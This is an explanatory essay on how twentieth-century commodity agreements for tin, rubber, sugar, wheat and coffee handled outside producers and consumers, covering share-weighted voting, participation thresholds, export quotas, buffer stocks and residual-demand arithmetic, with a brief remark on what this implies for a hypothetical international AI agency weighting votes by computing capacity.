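# Large producers and consumers outside commodity agreements, and what they imply for an AI agency

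## How commodity agreements counted shares, and what they left out

An international commodity agreement is a treaty among governments, usually of both exporting and importing countries, to influence the price or supply of one raw material. For much of the twentieth century, governments used such agreements to try to steady the markets for tin, coffee, cocoa, wheat, sugar and rubber. *International Commodity Agreements* (1975), a U.S. International Trade Commission report to the Senate, gives a fairly strict definition. An agreement must include several countries, both producers and consumers, and cover one commodity or a few related ones. It must also have an aim such as stable prices or adequate supplies, specific economic mechanisms for achieving that aim, and a central council to run the agreement. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, does not qualify because no consuming country belongs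 to it. The producers' schemes of the 1920s and 1930s do not qualify either, though they also had trouble with countries that stayed out.

Producers usually started the negotiations, usually when prices were low. Supply of many raw materials responds slowly to price. A coffee tree takes three to five years to bear and then bears for twenty-five to forty, so growers cannot quickly expand in a shortage or cut back in a glut. Bilder's *The International Coffee Agreement* reports that in the early 1960s coffee earned more than two-thirds of Colombia's foreign exchange and close to half of Brazil's. Importing countries had less at stake. They joined for secure supplies and predictable prices, even if those prices were higher than they would have liked.

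### Export quotas and buffer stocks

The agreements relied mainly on two instruments. (Wheat was the exception: importers promised to buy set amounts at no less than a floor price, and exporters to sell set amounts at no more than a ceiling.)

An export quota is the most that a member may export in a given period. Under the last tin treaty, the *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)*, concluded at Geneva in 1981, the council of members estimated production and consumption for the coming quarter and fixed the total tonnage that producing members could export. It then divided that total among them in proportion to what each had produced or exported in the last four quarters without controls. Each government had to hold its own miners and smelters to its quota. If a country exported more than 5 percent above its quota, the council could make it hand over extra tin or cash.

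A buffer stock is a reserve of a commodity and cash, which its manager uses to buy when the price is low and sell when it is high. Under the tin treaty, the ceiling price was 30 percent above the floor, with three equal bands between them. If the floor was 100, the manager could be a net buyer between 100 and 110, could trade between 110 and 120 only if the council authorised it, and could be a net seller between 120 and 130. At or below the floor, he had to keep offering to buy until the price rose or his money ran out. At or above the ceiling, he had to keep offering to sell until the price fell or his metal ran out. The council could suspend either duty.

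Buying tin used up the buffer stock's cash, so the council could impose export quotas by a two-thirds vote once metal filled 70 percent of the stock's maximum volume, and by an ordinary vote at 80 percent. With quotas in place, the stock no longer had to buy the whole surplus. But both instruments depended on membership. The quotas bound only producers that had signed the agreement, and the stock could spend only what members contributed or lenders would advance.

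### A thousand votes a side

In the Sixth Agreement, the producing members together held 1,000 votes and the consuming members another 1,000. Within each group, every country received a few initial votes, and the council divided the rest by share of production or consumption. Ordinary decisions required a majority of the votes cast in each group, and some decisions, such as the early use of quotas, required two-thirds in each. Neither group could therefore move the price range over the other's objection.

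Share-weighted votes were a real concession for governments used to one state, one vote. Bilder, a State Department lawyer who chaired the drafting group at the 1962 coffee conference, thought states accepted them in economic treaties because the votes reflected how much each country had at stake. Under the tin agreement, each member paid one two-thousandth of the council's administrative budget for every vote it held, and members paid into the buffer stock according to the same shares.

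The council divided the votes only among members, so each group's total was 1,000 regardless of the members' share of the world market. Leaving aside the initial votes, suppose four producers, A, B, C and D, account for 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of world output, and A stays out.

| Producer | Share of world output | Votes if all four join | Votes if A stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 400 | none |
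| B | 30% | 300 | 500 |
| C | 20% | 200 | 333 |
| D | 10% | 100 | 167 |
| Total votes | | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coverage of world output | | 100% | 60% |

B's output has not changed, but its votes have gone from 300 to 500. Before, the other three could outvote it. Now C and D together can only tie with it, so nothing passes in the producers' group unless B agrees or abstains. Coverage, the members' combined share of the market (here of world output), has dropped from 100 to 60 percent. If B and C left as well, D would hold all 1,000 votes while producing only a tenth of world output. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI agency that weighted votes by its members' computing capacity, a design that nobody has yet put into practice.

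The tin treaty had one restraint, a cap of 450 votes per member. Under that cap, C and D together could narrowly outvote B. But the cap only moves votes between members, so coverage stays at 60 percent.

The tin agreements are nearly a textbook case of votes that didn't reflect how much consumption was outside the agreement. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission, the consuming members of the first agreement, in force from 1956, accounted for some 40 percent of consumption outside the communist countries. By the fourth, in the early 1970s, the figure was about 70 percent. The consumers' group had 1,000 votes both times. Votes reflect the market fairly well when nearly everyone is a member, as in coffee. The 1962 coffee agreement covered about 95 percent of world imports and exports. Under its successor, in 1972–73, the United States held 386 of the importers' 1,000 votes and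 bought more than a third of the world's coffee imports.

For the Sixth Tin Agreement the distortion can be worked out roughly. Its annexes list each country's percentage of production or consumption, and Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, a legal history of the agreement's collapse, names the 22 members that it ended up with. Adding up their percentages gives about 82 percent of the listed production but only about 49 percent of the listed consumption. Japan, with 17 percent of listed consumption, would have had about 172 votes had every consumer on the list joined. Among the actual members its share comes to about 348. Malaysia goes from roughly 350 votes to 427 on the producers' side, not far below the cap. (These figures leave out initial votes, and the council updated the percentages every year, so the real tallies will have differed somewhat.)

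Negotiators knew that an agreement with too few members would be ineffective, so they included a participation threshold, a minimum share of the trade that had to join before the treaty took effect. The Sixth International Tin Agreement needed ratification by countries with 80 percent of listed production and 80 percent of listed consumption to enter into force definitively. Provisional entry required 65 percent of each.

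This safeguard was weaker than it looks. The percentages referred to lists that a United Nations conference had drawn up in 1980. The list of producers adds up to exactly 100 without China, which had been the world's fourth-largest tin exporter in 1974, so producers could have reached full participation on paper with a major exporter outside. If the percentages fell short, the governments that had ratified could still meet and bring the treaty into force among themselves. The treaty did not require coverage to stay above any level afterwards.

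### Four ways of being outside

Here, an outsider is a state that produces or consumes a significant amount of the good but does not belong to the agreement. States became outsiders in different ways, some of which gave the members more warning than others.

Some large producers and consumers never joined. China took no part in the tin agreements. The United States, which consumed about a quarter of the world's cocoa, helped to negotiate the 1972 cocoa agreement but declined to sign it, partly because it thought the price range too high. In such cases, the remaining governments at least knew what they were missing and could decide whether to go ahead without it.

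Others left at renewal. Most agreements ran for only a few years (five, in the case of tin), so each new treaty gave every member a chance to leave without breaking any promise. Members also lost little by leaving then. A tin member that withdrew mid-term without due notice lost its share of the buffer stock, whereas one that did not sign the next treaty got its share of the metal back within six months. Mallory describes how the United States and Bolivia declined to enter the Sixth Agreement because they had decided that it did not serve their interests. Their absence removed 27 percent of consumption and 16 percent of production, according to the treaty's own lists.

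A third group stayed out at first and joined later. The Soviet Union began selling large amounts of tin in 1957, most of it apparently bought from China, and its sales were the main reason the price fell below the agreed floor in September 1958. It became a member in 1971, but the U.S. International Trade Commission notes that by then it could no longer get Chinese tin. It may have joined because it had lost its reason for staying out, so its accession is poor evidence that membership had become more attractive.

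The last route is the hardest to guard against, because at the start there is almost nobody to recruit. Brazil had 1.23 percent of production on the Sixth Agreement's list, and a negotiator in 1980 could reasonably have treated its absence as negligible. But Brazilian mine output rose from 6,645 tonnes in 1979 to 44,000 in 1988, by which time the country was the world's largest producer. The agreement's buffer stock had run out of money in 1985. A participation threshold doesn't guard against this, because it measures shares on the day of entry, and the outsider that matters may not be large until years later.

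These descriptions apply to episodes more than to countries. The United States fits three of them in tin alone, because it stayed out of the first four agreements, joined the fifth in 1976, and left at the sixth.

### Outside producers and outside consumers

The effect of an outsider also depends on whether it is a producer or a consumer. No quota limits what an outside producer supplies. In the example of the four producers, suppose the council wants to cut world output from 100 units to 90. If all four are members, each cuts its output by a tenth. If A is outside and keeps producing 40 units, the members must cut 10 units from their combined 60, or a sixth of their output. But a higher price gives A reason to produce more. If A adds 5 units, the members must cut 15, a quarter of their output, to reach the same total.

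When a large consumer stays outside an agreement, the agreement loses its financial contributions and its help in enforcing the rules. An outside consumer normally adds no supply. The major exception is the American tin stockpile, which the government bought for defence and later sold down.

The amount of money a buffer stock loses when a consumer stays out depends on the treaty. In the first four tin agreements, only producers had to pay into the stock. Consuming members could contribute if they wished, but by 1975 only the Netherlands and France had done so, so a missing consumer made little difference. The Sixth Agreement split the cost of the main stock equally between producers and consumers, so an absent consumer now reduced its funding. The remaining members could cover part of the loss, but while the treaty was in force only provisionally, no member had to pay more than 125 percent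 of the amount implied by its listed share. Mallory reports that members raised enough for 20,000 tonnes of tin instead of the planned 30,000, a shortfall he connects with the defections, and that the whole stock, including borrowing, came to 40,000 tonnes instead of 50,000.

An agreement also loses help with policing quotas when an importer stays outside it, though this loss is less obvious. A producer with a quota always has some reason to export more than it is allowed, and customs officers at the receiving port are well placed to notice. Under the 1962 coffee agreement, importing members had customs refuse coffee from other members unless it came with a certificate of origin, and in some circumstances they also limited what they bought from non-members. An importer outside the agreement does neither, so members can sell to it beyond their quotas and outside producers can sell it as much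 as they like.

Consuming members of the tin agreement could refuse tin from non-members, but they could not stop non-members from trading with each other. By the end of 1958 they had agreed not to import tin from non-members, which, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission, closed the market for Soviet tin. In 1974, however, China exported 8,918 long tons of tin, 37 percent of it to the United States, which was also a non-member at the time. The council could not apply a quota to China or rely on a member's customs service to block the American imports. In 1975 the Commission warned that continued trade between non-members could damage the agreement's viability.

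## Rubber, sugar and wheat between the wars: why higher prices paid outsiders to expand

In the four-producer example, A stayed outside, kept selling its 40 units and added 5 more once the price rose. The Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) did much the same in the 1920s, when Britain restricted rubber exports from its colonies through colonial export laws rather than a treaty. Several countries signed a sugar agreement in 1931 and a wheat agreement in 1933, but neither lasted long. Outside producers did much of the damage to the rubber and sugar schemes, while most of the damage to the wheat agreement came from a member that exceeded its quota.

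### The British rubber scheme, 1922–28

A rubber tree takes at least five years to bear, so planters who respond to a high price sell their crop years later, in a different market. Frank and Musacchio, in *The International Natural Rubber Market, 1870-1930*, trace part of the glut of the early 1920s to trees planted between 1912 and 1916, which came into production around the recession of 1920–21. The New York price, once more than a dollar a pound, fell to about 16 cents. The glut persisted because planters had already spent most of their money on clearing land, planting and bringing in workers, and could not get it back by stopping.

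The British growers' association asked producers to cut output voluntarily by 25 percent from November 1920 and asked the government to step in. In October 1921 the Colonial Office appointed a committee under James Stevenson, an economic adviser. According to Wueschner's *Herbert Hoover, Great Britain, and the Rubber Crisis, 1923-1926*, the committee at first opposed restriction because Dutch producers would not support it. A year later it recommended restriction anyway, and the scheme took effect on 1 November 1922. It's debatable how badly the industry needed rescuing, since 46 of the 51 companies that supplied figures paid a dividend in 1922.

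The restrictions were compulsory in Malaya and Ceylon. According to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, written soon after the scheme ended, committees assessed the productive capacity of each estate. An estate could export a set percentage of this "standard production" at a low duty, but the duty rose to prohibitive rates if it exported more. The percentage started at 60, and the Hokitika Guardian (1922) reported that it would then move by 5 points a quarter to achieve an average price of 15 pence a pound. Planters could produce rubber for about 10 pence a pound, so 15 pence allowed a reasonable profit.

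By 1919 Malaya exported more rubber than the rest of the world combined, according to *About rubber*, a history of the Malayan industry. Growers in Sarawak, Borneo and southern India agreed to limit their exports if Malaya and Ceylon made restriction compulsory. So did British-owned estates in the Dutch East Indies, but they produced 25 to 30 percent of the rubber there, and the rest had no limit.

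Britain invited the Dutch government to impose a similar restriction on rubber output, but it refused, as Leo Amery, the British colonial secretary, confirmed in Parliament in July 1925 (Hansard 1925, *Rubber Output Restriction*). Frank and Musacchio say the Dutch were happy to take market share. Amery more or less conceded the point in the same exchange. He said a steadier price "must obviously benefit all producers who are not subject to restriction", though he saw no reason to expect any long-run harm to British interests.

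The price went well past the target and then fell back to where it had started. Wueschner gives these figures for New York, where the equivalent of the target was roughly 30 to 36 cents:

| Year | Low (cents per lb) | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 13.6 | 28.4 | 17.3 |
| 1923 | 24.8 | 37.1 | 29.6 |
| 1924 | 18.4 | 39.6 | 26.1 |
| 1925 | 34.2 | 123.0 | 72.5 |
| 1926 | 36.8 | 91.0 | 49.4 |
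| 1927 | 33.0 | 42.2 | 37.8 |
| 1928 | 16.8 | 41.2 | 22.3 |

Much of the 1925 peak in rubber prices came from demand for a new low-pressure tyre, which used about two pounds more rubber than the old kind. Manufacturers began making it while British exports were still restricted, and the London price rose from 18 pence in January to 56 in June. The British export quota moved by only 5 points a quarter, so it could not keep up with demand. Outsiders, who had no quota, could sell everything they had at nearly four times the price the committee had aimed for.

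From February 1926 to the end of that year, British estates could export their full standard production. In April the Colonial Office announced that restriction would resume if the price averaged less than 21 pence. An MP questions the higher figure in Hansard (1926), since 15 pence had been the fair return in 1922. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* reports that the permitted share was back at 60 percent from May 1927. It stayed there until the government lifted all controls on 1 November 1928. That month the London price fell to 8.52 pence, below the planters' estimated costs of six years before.

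Meanwhile, production in the Dutch East Indies had "largely increased", according to the survey. The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025) concludes that the higher prices encouraged production elsewhere and eroded Britain's market share. The size of this shift is less certain. Amery, the minister in charge of the scheme, told Parliament in 1925 that accurate statistics of Dutch East Indian acreage and output were not available.

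Outsiders caused only part of the fall in price. The United States consumed roughly three-quarters of the rubber from the Far East, and its manufacturers responded to the 1925 prices by using reclaimed rubber and redesigning the new tyre to need less. American consumption fell by about 25,000 tons in 1926, when the trade had expected it to rise by 25,000. British estates also helped bring the price down by exporting at their full standard for most of that year.

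The evidence that outside producers lowered the price is stronger for 1927 and 1928. The price fell in those years even though British exports were back at 60 percent of standard and, by 1928, American demand was picking up again because the cheap tyres of the previous two years had worn out. Growing supply from outside the scheme is the most likely cause, although traders who expected the controls to end would also have had reason to sell.

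Trees planted in response to the scheme could hardly have produced rubber before 1928, so most of the extra Dutch rubber must have come from trees already in the ground. A tree's yield keeps rising until it is 12 to 14 years old, so the plantings of the previous decade were still becoming more productive. Native growers in the Dutch East Indies could also tap their trees harder, and *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* describes some of them doing so with little regard for how long the trees would last. Trees planted in response to the prices of 1925 would have produced rubber only from about 1930, after the scheme had ended and during a depression.

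American buyers were also looking for new supplies. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, asked Congress for $500,000 to investigate where American companies might grow rubber, and the tyre maker Harvey Firestone leased a million acres in Liberia for 99 years. Neither effort could have affected the price by 1928, but the scheme had given its largest customer a reason to finance its competitors.

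### Sugar: an agreement without the protected growers

Cuba tried restricting sugar on its own from 1928, but the World Bank reports that rising American and Japanese output quickly undermined the effort. Thomas Chadbourne, a New York lawyer, then set out to bring other exporters into a joint plan. He particularly needed Java. He won it over in the opening talks, according to *Bruselská dohoda (1931) jako kontroverzní pokus řešit problémy světové výroby a obchodu*, a Czech study of the agreement by Skřivan and Drábek. In May 1931 seven producers signed an agreement at Brussels. Time listed them as Cuba, Java, Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Belgium and Hungary. They accepted limits on production and exports for five years, and Cuba took the largest cut.

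The agreement helped to reduce stocks but ended in 1935. The World Bank says it "collapsed" because output increased in countries that had not joined, though that word may be a little strong for an agreement that had nearly run its term. Its members knew they needed more countries to join. In March 1934 the government told Parliament that the members had met British and American representatives in London to explore a wider agreement. The talks had gone so poorly that the participants could not recommend even another meeting (Hansard, 1934). A broader pact among 21 nations followed only in 1937.

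Sugar is a weaker example than rubber of outsiders responding to the members' price, because many governments kept out imports to protect their own growers, who planted according to the domestic price. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chadbourne Plan*, the plan relied on sugar tariffs falling and consumption rising, but governments turned further towards self-sufficiency in the Depression. Much of the outside expansion would probably have happened without any agreement, and it would still have hurt Cuba and Java. But because they had agreed to produce less, they could not defend their share.

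### Wheat: a member over its quota

The wheat agreement of August 1933 included nine exporters and twelve importers. It divided most of the expected world import demand for 1933–34, 560 million bushels, into export quotas. Hansard (1933) gives Canada 200 million, Argentina 110 million, Australia 105 million, the United States 47 million, and Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia a combined 50 to 54 million. This left 44 to 48 million bushels for Russia and other exporters that the agreement did not name. The exporters also promised to cut the following year's exportable production by 15 percent, and the importers agreed to lower their tariffs once the world price rose far enough.

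The Soviet Union was the obvious potential outsider, or at least a participant without a fixed limit. As the others were signing, the Auckland Star's *Argentine Signs* (1933) reported that consultations with the Russians were continuing "without finality". But only about 8 percent of expected trade was left for the Soviet Union and everyone else.

The excess came from Argentina. Days before the signing, its agriculture minister had said the country might stay out of the agreement. By June 1934, Argentina had already shipped more than its quota for the year ending in July. *World Wheat Control*, a New Zealand newspaper article, reports a final excess of 32.4 million bushels. That was 29 percent of Argentina's quota and at least two-thirds of the amount the agreement had left for the Soviet Union and other exporters.

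The other three large exporters kept within their limits, but this is weak evidence that the agreement worked, because they may simply have had less wheat to sell. Time's *International Wheat Back Slappers* pointed out that drought had hit all of them and spared only Argentina. In May 1935 the wheat committee blamed Argentina for the agreement's failure, according to the Horowhenua Chronicle's *Attempt to Patch Up Wheat Agreement* (1935). The World Bank blames weak monitoring and a bumper harvest. The two explanations are compatible, because Argentina had a good crop and nobody could stop it from selling.

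A member that exceeds its quota lowers the price just as an expanding outsider does, but the remedy is different. Recruiting more countries would not have stopped Argentina's excess shipments, because the agreement needed inspection and a penalty to do that.

### What is left for members to sell

How much outsiders hurt members depends on the members' share of world sales (*s*), how much buyers cut back when the price rises, and how much outsiders expand. Economists measure the last two with elasticities, the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by 1 percent. Here *e* is the elasticity of world demand and *h* is the elasticity of outsiders' supply, both written as positive numbers.

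Residual demand is world demand at a given price minus what outsiders supply at that price. Suppose world sales are 100 and the price goes up by 1 percent. Buyers take *e* fewer units. Outsiders began with 100(1 − *s*) units, so they sell (1 − *s*)*h* more. Members lose both amounts from their own sales of 100*s*. As a percentage of those sales, the loss is

(*e* + (1 − *s*)*h*) / *s*

and this is the elasticity of residual demand. If everyone is a member, it is just *e*. As the members' share falls it rises for two reasons, because there are more outsiders to expand and fewer members to absorb the loss. When it is below 1, a small price rise brings members more revenue. Above 1, they lose more in sales than they gain in price.

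If *e* = 0.3, *h* = 1 and members hold the price 20 percent above its starting level of 1, world demand falls from 100 units to 94. The table compares outsiders who begin with 10 units and those who begin with 40.

| | Outsiders start at 10 | Outsiders start at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of residual demand | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Outsiders' sales | 10 to 12 | 40 to 48 |
| Members' sales | 90 to 82 | 60 to 46 |
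| Members' revenue | 90 to 98.4 | 60 to 55.2 |
| Outsiders' revenue | 10 to 14.4 | 40 to 57.6 |
| Yearly surplus if members do not cut | 8 | 14 |

Restriction raises members' revenue when outsiders start with 10 percent of world sales. If outsiders start with 40 percent, members lose almost a quarter of their sales and earn less, while outsiders' revenue rises by 44 percent. On these assumptions, members need about 71 percent of world sales for a 20 percent price rise to increase their revenue.

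The last row shows an agreement that relies on a buffer stock. If members go on producing 60 units while outsiders sell 48, supply is 108 and buyers want 94. The stock has to buy the other 14 every year that the price stays up. After five years it would hold 70 units, more than the members produce in a year. If outsiders had been producing 10 units before the price rose, it would hold 40. These figures assume that members keep their output constant. If members also responded to the higher price with an elasticity of 1, the surplus would be 26 units a year in both cases.

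In the same example, a large producer has reason to refuse to join. Suppose the outsider with 40 units joined and everybody cut sales by 6 percent. It would sell 37.6 units and earn 45.1, which is more than the 40 it earned with no scheme but less than the 57.6 it earns by staying out while others restrict. It does best by refusing, as long as the others still restrict without it. In 1922 the Dutch refusal did not deter the British for long, and the Dutch got the higher price without cutting anything.

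The formula is a linear approximation that works best for small changes. The Stevenson committee wanted to roughly double the price of rubber, which at its 1925 peak was about seven times the 1922 average. Neither elasticity is likely to stay constant over changes that large.

Members also save the cost of what they do not produce, so their profit can rise even when their revenue falls. In the second case they lose 4.8 in revenue but make 14 fewer units, so their profit rises if each of those units would have cost more than about 0.34 to produce, roughly a third of the original price. A rubber estate saves less than the full cost of each unit it does not produce, because it has already paid for the land and the trees and saves mainly the labour of tapping.

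Time matters most, because outsiders can do little in the first months of a restriction and much more after several years. If *h* is 0.2, outsiders who start at 40 add less than 2 units, and members' revenue rises from 60 to 62.9. Revenue instead falls to 55.2 at *h* = 1 and to 45.6 at *h* = 2. A restriction can therefore look successful for long enough that its members keep it going, while outsiders plant trees whose output will later wipe out the members' gain.

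Finally, *h* measures only the expansion caused by the price. When outsiders are growing for other reasons, as the protected sugar growers were, members' sales shrink even if the agreement hardly raises the price.

### The 1934 rubber agreement brings the Dutch in

In the Depression the Dutch no longer had a British restriction to benefit from. *The Most Modern Way*, a conference paper on Malayan rubber, describes a London price of 6.5 pence and falling, with 80 percent of the sterling rubber companies selling below cost. In 1934 the British, Dutch and French empires agreed to control exports together. The British and Dutch alone accounted for about 95 percent of production, according to *Time*. With *s* at 0.95 and the same elasticities as before, the elasticity of residual demand is about 0.37, well below 1, so restriction would have raised members' revenue. That prospect may be why the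 Dutch changed their minds. Staying out was profitable only while others restricted, and by the early 1930s the choice was between joining a scheme and having none.

The World Bank reports that prices kept swinging under the new agreement until the Second World War ended it. But its controls held back supply, which the British had been unable to do alone. Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, finds a large gap between what South-East Asia could produce and what the controls let it export in 1940 and 1941. The economists P. T. Bauer and K. E. Knorr later criticised the agreement for protecting investors in a way that left yields stagnant and the industry decadent, effects that the formula does not include.

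Bringing in the outside producers also left the largest consumer, the United States, with fewer places to buy rubber. It could still use less natural rubber by turning to substitutes. Americans often saw reclaimed rubber as the first defence against high cartel prices, and by 1940 synthetic rubber gave them a stronger threat. That September Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's rubber purchases, told President Roosevelt that the sellers were "not enthusiastic about our building synthetic plants". Jones was also reluctant to pay for the plants, and the United States had little synthetic capacity when Japan cut off almost all of its natural rubber in 1942.

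## Wheat and coffee, 1949–1989: bringing importers in and penalising non-members

In 1934 nobody could stop Argentina from shipping more wheat than its quota allowed. In 1942 Argentina, Australia, Canada, the United States and Britain agreed on a draft wheat convention with export quotas that buyers would help enforce. Importing members would refuse wheat from any exporter that had already filled its quota. The draft never took effect. By 1947 wheat was scarce, and negotiators turned to guaranteed purchases and sales instead. Coffee producers got a working system of quotas enforced by importers in the 1960s.

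### Wheat: Argentina stays out, then Britain

Under the four-year agreement of 1949, exporters had to sell guaranteed amounts of wheat at no more than $1.80 a bushel. Importers had to buy those amounts at no less than a floor price, which fell from $1.50 to $1.20 over the period. The U.S. International Trade Commission lists Australia, Canada, France and the United States as the exporting members. Argentina, which had helped write the 1942 draft, stayed out in 1949 and again in 1953. Wheat outside the agreement generally sold for more than the members' ceiling, so an exporter that joined would have had to sell part of its crop for less. The Soviet Union was not an exporting member either, though the Commission gives no reason, and it had joined by the 1962 agreement.

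Argentina's absence probably did the members little harm. Argentina charged more than they did, so it was not undercutting them, and the United States and Canada supplied about two-thirds of the wheat in world trade and held virtually all the stocks.

By 1953 wheat was becoming plentiful, but the new agreement raised the ceiling to $2.05 and the floor to $1.55. Britain, the world's largest commercial importer, had belonged to the first agreement but stayed out of the second because of the higher price range. It also stayed out of the third, in 1956, because it thought the agreement no longer suited the market. The price range seems to explain both absences. Exporters had a reason to stay out when the ceiling was below the market price, as did importers when the floor was high and prices looked likely to fall.

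The Commission's figures, which are annual averages, show how much trade the agreements lost. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| | 1949–53 | 1953–56 | 1956–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wheat trade (million tonnes) | 25.8 | 26.3 | 34.6 |
| Members' imports (million tonnes) | 22.2 | 13.7 | 20.1 |
| Members' imports as a share of world trade | 86% | 52% | 58% |
| Guaranteed amounts as a share of world trade | 59% | 41% | 23% |
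| Actual sales under the agreement as a share of world trade | 56% | 27% | 16% |

The drop in 1953 came mostly from importers leaving. The further drop after 1956 came because members guaranteed only 40 percent of their imports, down from 78 percent, even though their share of world imports rose slightly.

Even so, the price stayed within the agreed range through the 1950s. The Commission attributes this mainly to the American and Canadian governments, which bought up surplus wheat and kept it off the market. Britain could therefore buy wheat at a steady price without promising anything in return. Its absence meant that the agreement covered less of the wheat trade, but there is little sign that it lowered the price.

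In 1959 the members cut the ceiling price from $2.00 to $1.90, and major importers rejoined. Each importer promised to buy a set percentage of its commercial wheat from members as long as the price stayed below the ceiling. The 1967 agreement went further and called for importers to buy as much as possible from members.

The Soviet Union and Brazil did not join in 1967. Governments had settled the main terms during the Kennedy Round, a set of trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and countries outside GATT could not reopen them. But members were responsible for most of the failures. Their governments would no longer pay to hold large stocks, the price fell below the minimum, and the United States subsidised exports at less than the minimum. A promise to buy from members could not support the price while members were selling below the minimum.

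### Coffee: quotas that customs officers could check

During the Second World War, the United States had already set annual quotas on coffee imports from members and non-members alike, under a 1940 agreement with 14 Latin American producers. In August 1961 the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, offered to help enforce a new agreement through import controls.

The offer was expensive for the United States. The U.S. Comptroller General later estimated that the higher coffee prices transferred an average of $314 million a year to producing countries in 1964–67, equal to about 8 percent of official American aid. Bohman and Jarvis, in *El acuerdo internacional del café*, an economic study of sales to non-members, attribute the policy to American fears that a collapse in coffee prices would destabilise Latin America. European members had similar reasons to support their former colonies. Producers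 still depended on coffee in 1985, when it earned 51 percent of Colombia's reported foreign exchange and between 25 and 63 percent of export revenue in five Central American countries, according to Foli (2015), in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*.

The 1962 agreement controlled exports in three steps:

1. Each year the council estimated world coffee imports and the probable exports of non-members, and used the two figures to set a total quota. This was an attempt to estimate residual demand.
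2. Each exporting member received its percentage of the total, divided into roughly equal quarterly amounts.
3. Customs officers in importing member countries turned away coffee that arrived without a valid certificate of origin.

The quotas applied only to "traditional markets". Exporters could sell as much as they liked to 29 "new markets", countries where people drank little coffee. Coffee that passed through a non-member country on its way to a member needed no certificate. Traders soon combined the two rules by buying coffee shipped to the new markets, where it was cheaper, and sending it on to member countries, where the quotas had raised the price. The Commission describes the amounts as substantial.

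In 1966 and 1967 the council tried to stop traders from making surplus coffee legal just by sending it through another port. Members' coffee that travelled through a non-member country now needed a certificate with council-issued stamps that matched the amount shipped.

The council also limited each importing member's purchases from non-member producers to their 1960–62 average. This restricted outsiders much more than anything the British had in the 1920s, when the Dutch could sell as much rubber as they liked. A coffee producer outside the agreement could keep its old sales to members but could not expand them, however high the price rose. In the residual demand formula, this brought *h*, outsiders' response to a higher price, close to zero in the markets that bought most of the world's coffee.

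By the 1980s hardly any exported coffee came from non-member producers. Bohman and Jarvis put members' share of world exports at 99 percent. Akiyama and Varangis (1989), in the World Bank working paper *Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's Export Quota System*, put it at over 95 percent. The import limit's contribution is hard to judge, because members of the 1962 agreement already accounted for about 95 percent of exports before the limit existed. But the limit did give a small producer that wanted to expand a good reason to join.

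Export controls did not stop members from growing too much coffee. From 1968 the larger exporters paid 60 cents into a diversification fund for every bag they sold in the quota markets, to help growers move into other activities. By 1972 the fund had approved 25 projects. The new agreement also set national production goals.

The quotas lapsed at the end of 1972 because exporters and importers could not agree on prices after the dollar lost value and frosts damaged the Brazilian crop. Non-members had little to do with the lapse. Another severe frost in 1975 kept prices above the range that members had agreed on, so the quotas did not return until October 1980, according to Akiyama and Varangis, or October 1981, according to Bohman and Jarvis.

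### Why exporters sold surplus coffee cheaply

In the 1980s, importing members bought between 80 and 90 percent of the world's coffee imports. The non-member market consisted mainly of the Soviet Union, most of Eastern Europe and nearly all developing countries that imported coffee. Exporting members could sell there without a quota. The rules forbade them from charging non-members less than they charged members, but they did anyway.

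A small example shows why. Two exporters, X and Y, each grow 100 bags. With no agreement, they sell 170 bags to future members and 30 to other countries, all at $100 a bag. An agreement then cuts sales to members to 160 bags, and the price members pay rises to $120. The other 40 bags go to non-members, who will buy the extra 10 only if their price falls, say to $75. X was already a large exporter when members divided up the quotas, so its quota is 95 bags. Y has grown since then and has a quota of only 65.

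| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bags sold to members at $120 | 95 | 65 |
| Bags sold to non-members at $75 | 5 | 35 |
| Revenue with no agreement | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Revenue with the agreement | $11,775 | $10,425 |
| Revenue from sales to members only | $11,400 | $7,800 |

Once Y has filled its quota, it can sell its remaining coffee only to non-members. These sales are profitable if each bag costs less than $75 to grow and ship. The agreement hardly raises Y's revenue even with these sales. Without them, Y would be better off with no agreement, unless the 35 bags it stopped producing would have cost more than about $63 each.

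Non-members pay $45 less than members but gain only $25 from the agreement, because they would have paid $100 without it. Bohman and Jarvis reach the same conclusion with a more general model, in which the free-trade price lies between the member and non-member prices. An importer outside the agreement therefore has no financial reason to join, except perhaps to get a steadier price.

The real quotas had the same flaw as those in the example. Members set them in 1962 roughly according to existing export shares, and only partly adjusted them as some countries became cheaper or larger producers. Raising one country's quota meant cutting another's, so the countries with the most surplus coffee sold it outside the agreement.

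Some governments encouraged sales to non-members more than others. Between 1982 and 1985 Indonesia gave its exporters rights to the member market according to how well they did in the non-member market, so a trader could accept a low price from a non-member to win the right to sell to a member at a high one. In 1987–88 Honduras taxed exports to members but not exports to non-members. It then changed the policy under pressure from the coffee organisation, because the tax made the difference between the two prices explicit. Brazil's auction of rights to its quota in 1988 had much the same effect but was less obvious. Most African producers of robusta, a cheaper type of coffee, taxed exports so heavily that growers had little reason to produce more than the quota, and those countries did not expand their sales to non-members.

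### The volume and the discount

Non-members bought an average of 5.7 million 60-kilogram bags of coffee a year in 1975–80, when there were no quotas, and 9.9 million in 1981–85, when quotas were in force. Bohman and Jarvis's figures imply that total annual exports grew by about 4 million bags between the two periods, so almost all of the growth went to non-members.

The price gap appeared at the same time. Non-members had paid about the same as members in the late 1970s. In 1981–85 they paid about 25 percent less on average, and the discount grew from 19 percent in 1982 to 40 percent in 1984. The actual discounts were probably larger, because exporting governments reported the prices themselves and some seem to have overstated them to hide discounts that broke the rules. They also bartered coffee with Eastern Europe, which makes the price hard to work out. Akiyama and Varangis mention reports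 of discounts of up to 50 percent from members with large stocks.

The averages hide large differences among exporters:

| Exporter | Share of exports sold to non-members, 1975–80 | Share, 1981–85 | Non-member price as a percentage of member price, 1981–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 11.1% | 17.7% | 74 |
| Indonesia | 2.4% | 38.1% | 57 |
| Costa Rica | 5.9% | 29.6% | 54 |
| Mexico | 3.2% | 21.8% | 58 |
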